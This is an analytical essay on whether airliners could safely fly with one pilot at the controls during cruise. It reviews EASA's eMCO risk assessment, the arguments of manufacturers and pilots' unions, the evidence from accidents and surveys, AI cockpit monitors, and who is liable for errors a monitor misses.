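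An aircraft falling from 36,000 feet at the rate of the steeper dive would reach the ground in little more than a minute. That is far too little time for a sleeping colleague to help, or for a ground operator who must first work out what is happening. An automatic recovery system could act in time, but could not easily determine which pilot's inputs to follow. Once the co-pilot was restrained, a system like Autoland could have landed the aircraft even without the spare pilots.

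The earliest warning may have come before the flight. The German aviation site airliners.de reports in *Flydubai-Copilot galt vor Cockpit-Angriff als Sicherheitsrisiko* that the co-pilot had previously been considered a security risk at Oman Air. No cockpit monitor would have had that information. In *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026), airline executives say that such a pilot is hard to guard against.

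A second pilot can stop a deliberate crash but is also another possible attacker. Suppose every pilot has the same small chance *q* of trying to crash a flight, and a colleague defeats a share *r* of attempts. The chance of a deliberate crash is then about 2*q*(1 − *r*) with two pilots, and *q* with a lone pilot and nothing to stop an attempt. The second pilot therefore reduces the risk if colleagues defeat more than half of all attempts. Nobody knows *r*, and a colleague's presence probably also lowers *q*, since the Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain had left. Extended minimum-crew operations would look worst on this measure, because they keep two possible attackers on board but leave each alone at the controls for hours, not just for a toilet break.

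### Why accident reports cannot settle the question

Like the airline accidents that the NTSB reviewed, these cases cannot show how often a second person or a machine succeeds, because they include only accidents that happened. If a second Uber operator had prevented the crash by telling a colleague to put the phone away, that success would not appear among them.

Investigators also have to infer what a different crew would have done. They can calculate a stopping distance, but not whether a second Uber operator would have been looking at the road or at the laptop. IANS's *Flydubai aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot* (2026) reports that the head of the Federation of Indian Pilots made that claim the day after the attack. The claim may well be right, but investigators had not yet published any recordings.

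Knowing the outcome makes such judgements less reliable. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who read accounts of unfamiliar historical events and were told the outcome rated it as more predictable than people who were not told did. Anyone who knows how the Helios flight ended will find it hard to hear that horn as the pilots did, as a puzzling alarm with an ordinary explanation.

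Even if a second person would have prevented an accident, adding one was not necessarily the best remedy. UPI (2014) reported that Wendy Tadros, the safety board's chair, said removing any one of the 18 factors in the Lac-Mégantic accident might have changed the outcome. More hand brakes would have held the train without a conductor, and different wiring might have done so too. The accident can therefore support arguments for both a larger crew and a better machine.

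Reports on incidents that ended well correct some of this bias. *Incapacitation After Takeoff* (Young, 2026) describes an Airbus A320 leaving Surabaya, Indonesia, whose first officer noticed one minute after takeoff that the captain was unresponsive. This was within the critical first three minutes of the 1 per cent rule, and a collection of crash reports would leave out successes like the first officer's response. Earlier 737 crews had also survived pressurisation problems, and the Greek investigators criticised the manufacturer's response to those incidents. The misunderstanding was therefore not limited to the two Helios pilots.

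A single accident can still prove that a failure is possible, and several of these failures are missing from the experiments on crew size and monitoring. Researchers recruit cooperative pilots for simulator studies, so none of these studies tests what happens when one pilot locks the other out of the cockpit. Researchers also choose which equipment is switched on, whereas Uber had disabled its car's factory-fitted automatic braking. No experiment included well-meaning outsiders like the firefighters at Nantes, who put out a fire on a train and in doing so released its brakes.

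## What regulators, manufacturers and pilots conclude for airliners

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to let one pilot fly large aircraft alone in cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. EASA began work on rules that would allow this. *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the terms of reference for that work, sets the goal of making eMCO possible and at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights. In June 2025, researchers commissioned by EASA concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that eMCO would be that safe.

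### How the European assessment worked

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study behind *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The report uses a framework that divides the crew's work into four tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with contingencies. It covers 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to an engine failure or a hijack. For each, it compares what two pilots do now with what would happen if one pilot were at the controls and the other asleep, then assesses whether any proposed equipment or procedure would make up the difference.

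The team drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, the survey of European pilots and the two simulator experiments in Munich. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the organisations the team consulted, including Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airlines' association and pilots' unions. The unions attended all three workshops, while Airbus is on the attendance list only for the last one, in January 2025.

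The method Rutten and colleagues used can identify which protections are lost when the second pilot leaves to rest, but it cannot measure how much each one reduces the risk of an accident. They did not estimate how many accidents each arrangement would cause.

### A failed system and a change of route

If a system malfunctions in cruise, such as the hydraulics, one of two pilots can fly while the other runs the checklist, and they confirm important steps with each other. A lone pilot has to notice the alert, find the right procedure and carry it out while flying. A single fault can have several effects in the cockpit, which makes the right procedure harder to recognise, and there is no second pilot to object to a wrong choice.

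If the failure is complex, the pilot ends the solo period and calls the colleague. But the colleague's sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and in that time an airliner at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles. The assessment therefore makes a working autopilot a precondition for eMCO. This condition is demanding because some failures also disable the autopilot, as the hydraulic leak in NASA's simulator did.

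Failures that trigger no alert are the hardest to catch. Detecting GPS spoofing, for example, depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness, and under eMCO only one person is awake to notice it. Rutten and colleagues conclude that, to be equally safe in this scenario, eMCO would need a system or procedure that helps the pilot choose the right actions and cross-checks them.

Another scenario is a strategic change of speed, height or heading. Many such changes are routine, and the pilots can agree on others, such as passing north of a forecast storm, before one of them rests. The pilot flying then only carries out a decision both have already considered.

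Suppose, however, that the airspace to the north closes without warning. The pilot has to choose between a longer southern route, which leaves less spare fuel, and turning back. A machine could check the fuel calculation, but whether the margin is comfortable depends on how the pilot expects the weather to develop.

In a case like this the pilot is supposed to end the solo period. Rutten and colleagues could not give detailed criteria for when to do so, because it depends on the flight and the pilot's condition. A tired pilot who underestimates the problem may not call for help, so the same error of judgement can lead to a bad decision and prevent anyone else from checking it.

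### The finding on cross-checks

In ten of the 25 scenarios, the team found that equal safety would require something to replace the missing cross-check. They expect an aircraft system could do this for some predictable tasks, but say current technology certainly cannot do it for every task and decision. For the rest, pilots would have to check their own work, which reveals slips better than mistakes.

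The tests of automated monitors support this division, but Rutten and colleagues did not test an automated cross-checker. Their claim that nobody has identified a solution for the missing cross-check is based on what they had found by mid-2025, and a later system might do better.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) considers flights with only one pilot on board. If that pilot collapses, the aircraft must be able to abandon a takeoff, choose an airport and land by itself. Because the aircraft would have to be able to fly autonomously, the pilot would mainly be there to make decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen. That is an awkward job for a person, who would watch for hours and then have to make a difficult decision at short notice.

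They also cite US accident data from the 1980s. In 32 cases of incapacitation on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all on flights with one pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The charter figures probably exaggerate the danger, because a lone pilot who felt ill and landed safely would not appear in accident data. The 51 recoveries are more informative, though 51 in a row could still occur if the second pilot failed as often as once in 17 cases.

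### The verdict and its limits

EASA accepted the conclusion that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", but added that the reference was current cockpits. It named five problem areas: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs. Better software would not solve the last problem, because healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, and the solo period in the study lasted two and a half hours, with the pilot's seat belt fastened throughout.

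The researchers did not show that eMCO would cause more accidents, but EASA wants evidence that it would be equally safe before allowing it. The FRA takes a similar approach to large railroads that want one-person crews.

Such evidence was hard to assemble because the manufacturers did not give the team details of their planned systems. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed seven design aims, including managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break. Rutten and colleagues could not judge whether the aircraft would achieve these aims without knowing how its safety features worked, which made a favourable verdict nearly impossible. The manufacturers may have had good commercial reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can't tell whether they have an answer to the cross-checking problem.

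### The case for a redesigned cockpit

Supporters of eMCO can point out that airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap in cruise for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. Rutten and colleagues consider an unplanned end to an eMCO period about as risky as waking a colleague from such a nap. An eMCO flight would also have protections that today's naps lack. EASA's terms of reference call for an aircraft certified for the purpose, with incapacitation detection and automated help in managing failures, as well as an enhanced control centre on the ground and mental health screening for pilots.

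On this view, a lone pilot in a new cockpit only has to do as well as today's crews, who trapped 18 per cent of the deviations on the flights Berman studied. Some researchers think engineers can build such a cockpit. Faber proposed one in 2013, and Harris subtitled a 2023 paper "Designing the Aircraft May Be the Easy Part".

Airbus also argues that eMCO would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better during cruise. A pilot who has slept over the Atlantic may well be more alert for the landing. Rutten and colleagues agree that pilots would have more opportunities to rest, but could not say whether they would be less tired.

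The comparison with naps is imperfect because a nap is short and occasional, whereas eMCO would make solo flying routine, for up to two and a half hours at a time. A risk acceptable for 45 minutes on some flights may not be acceptable for several hours on every long flight.

eMCO could also save airlines money by reducing the number of pilots on long flights, which often carry a third or fourth so that the crew can rest in turn. Dropping one pilot from a crew of three would cut pilot hours on that flight by a third. But Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit, because they assume that the legal limits on pilots' flying and duty time will stay the same. Airlines would then pay for new equipment and training without being able to fly longer routes with two pilots. The business case therefore seems to depend on relaxing those limits too, which would need its own evidence about fatigue.

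### The case for keeping two pilots

The international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) put the opposing case to ICAO in August 2025. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, they argue that automation should be a resource for the crew and not a replacement. They also want any change to the two-pilot standard to improve safety, whereas EASA would accept today's level of safety.

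This difference matters even if the new monitors work well. Suppose two pilots miss 3 per cent of serious errors, and one pilot with a new monitor misses 2 per cent. The lone pilot would pass EASA's test. But if the monitor also caught two-thirds of the errors that both pilots miss, two pilots with the monitor would miss only 1 per cent, so removing a pilot would double the number of missed errors. The real gain from keeping the second pilot could be smaller, since Skitka's pairs of students were no better than individuals at catching the errors of a shared aid. Breast screening is more encouraging for the unions, because two radiologists with AI found more cancers than any other combination.

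The unions' other main argument is that a second pilot can help with events nobody planned for. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* (2025) describes how an engine exploded on a Qantas Airbus A380 carrying 469 people in 2010. Debris cut hundreds of cables, and the aircraft's computers advised the crew to pump fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored the advice and landed safely. An automated checker that relied on the same damaged wiring could have accepted it. But the cockpit held five pilots, so the flight doesn't show how well one or two would have coped.

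The same article reports that at a 2025 conference, the technology researcher Sami Makaleinen argued that pilots also calm each other, relieve boredom and check their perceptions by asking whether the other heard a strange noise. James Blundell of Cranfield University added that a colleague can talk a startled pilot through the first moments of an emergency. These benefits are plausible, and the captain in Munich who became less tired once a colleague returned is a small example, but nobody has measured how many errors a colleague's company prevents.

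The three federations overstate the evidence on fatigue. They write that the European research indicates an increase in fatigue for the pilot left alone, but the Munich experiment had no two-pilot crews for comparison, so it could not show an increase.

The pilots' better reply to Airbus is that there are other ways to help tired pilots. In *RCO Update*, Francis (2025) quotes Dave Semanchik, a lawyer at the US pilots' union ALPA, as saying that countries with fatigue problems need better rest rules, "not fewer pilots". Stricter rest rules would cost airlines money while eMCO might save it, which helps explain why the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls eMCO commercially driven (Aviationline, *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*).

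The unions have an interest too, because fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* (2026) acknowledges this and warns that cuts in the cockpit would spread to "the cabin, the ramp, the tower". This interest doesn't make the unions' safety arguments wrong. But Francis writes that ALPA will oppose reduced crews in any form and under any name, which suggests that even a successful trial would not change its position.

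### What pilots and passengers have told surveys

The European study surveyed roughly 6,300 people but did not measure support for eMCO. Of the respondents, 4,161 gave information about incapacitation or impairment. The questionnaire did not define "subtle incapacitation", so the replies probably mix illness with ordinary tiredness. In their report on single-pilot operations, Rutten and colleagues write that pilots were concerned that flying alone would bring loneliness, boredom and fatigue, and that the workload would become unsustainable during takeoff, landing or emergencies. They do not give the share of pilots who held these views.

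After the A350 experiment, almost all participants raised concerns about losing monitoring and cross-checking. Their opinion is more informed because they had just tried flying alone, but there were only nine crews.

The ITF's campaign page says travellers "overwhelmingly want two pilots at the controls", but cites no survey. In 2017 the bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would fly in a plane with no pilot, and 54 per cent said they were unlikely to, while 17 per cent said they were likely to. The answers are weak evidence of what travellers think of eMCO, which keeps two pilots on board. A useful survey would explain this and add that the second pilot might be asleep when something went wrong.

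### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Even before the verdict, in January 2025, EASA had moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It has since turned its rulemaking towards the "smart cockpit", meaning new technology for crews of two. Such a cockpit would monitor the pilots, reduce their workload and include a solution to security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only if these technologies are first shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flights.

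That order is sensible because, while both pilots are still on board, an airline can count the errors that the second pilot catches and the monitor misses. But these flights cannot show how a lone pilot would behave after months of relying on the monitor, so EASA would still need to test that separately. The timetable may change again, because EASA promised in its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) that a fully revised safety plan will apply from 2027.

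*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the separate rules EASA is writing for AI. The first proposal, issued in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to "advanced automation", including uses where the human may be remote or absent. A program that questions a pilot's choice of airport would fit the first proposal, but an AI that takes over from a collapsed pilot looks more like advanced automation, for which the rules are less developed.

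Developers are mostly offering tools to help pilots, who remain in charge. In September, EASA showcased ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries. One of them, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It shares its name with FORDEC, a decision checklist that runs from facts and options to a final check. The crew in Munich that had chosen Lisbon discovered the mistake while working through FORDEC together, so helping with the checklist is a promising task for an assistant, though a lone pilot would have to take the time to use it.

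Other companies are starting with small aircraft. According to Siff, Merlin is developing a virtual safety pilot that is meant to fly autonomously later, and Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot hazards such as other aircraft. Many small aircraft have only one pilot anyway, so these products can add a check without removing a person. Success in small aircraft would not show that they can replace an airline pilot. The FAA has meanwhile become stricter about some small jets by ending the Citation exemptions.

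Supporters of eMCO submitted no paper at ICAO's Assembly in 2025. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, credits the unions' preparation, but EASA's verdict three months earlier had also left supporters with little evidence to present. The unions' document was an information paper, so the Assembly did not settle the matter. Francis expects the idea to return in ICAO's technical groups. In the United States, 190 members of the House and 35 senators have signed letters supporting two-pilot crews.

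In December 2026 the ITF joined ALPA and IFALPA's "Safety Starts with 2" campaign (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). This added cabin crew, ground staff and engineers to the coalition. The ITF's member unions had already voted to oppose eMCO in October 2024.

### Who answers for a missed error

Replacing the second pilot with an AI monitor would not change the airline's liability to passengers. If the monitor missed an error and passengers were hurt, their first claim would still be against the airline. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay up to about $200,000 per passenger in proven damages, even if it was not at fault. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

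The airline or the passengers might then pursue the manufacturer. A new EU law on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But a missed error does not prove a defect. An altitude alerter that stays silent at the height where it should sound is clearly faulty, whereas a learned monitor certified to catch 95 per cent of errors will miss one in 20 even when it works as certified. The airline and the regulator accepted that rate when they chose to rely on the monitor, so they share responsibility.

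In practice, the remaining human may take the blame. After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

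Airline pilots could end up in the same position. One of Airbus's seven design aims is to preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities, and Kairós says of its assistant that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Leaving the decision to the pilot is reasonable when the assistant offers a suggestion the pilot can examine, but less so when the monitor stays silent, because the pilot may be unable to tell whether it checked the setting and found it correct or never checked it.

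Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to publish which errors a monitor is designed to catch and how often it misses them. If the monitor missed more than the published rate, the manufacturer would have to explain why. For errors outside the list, the airline would have to show that its procedures gave the pilot enough time and information to catch them alone. Manufacturers would also need to report misses across the whole fleet, because a flaw in a monitor's software is present in every aircraft that carries it, whereas a co-pilot's blind spot affects only that pilot's flights.
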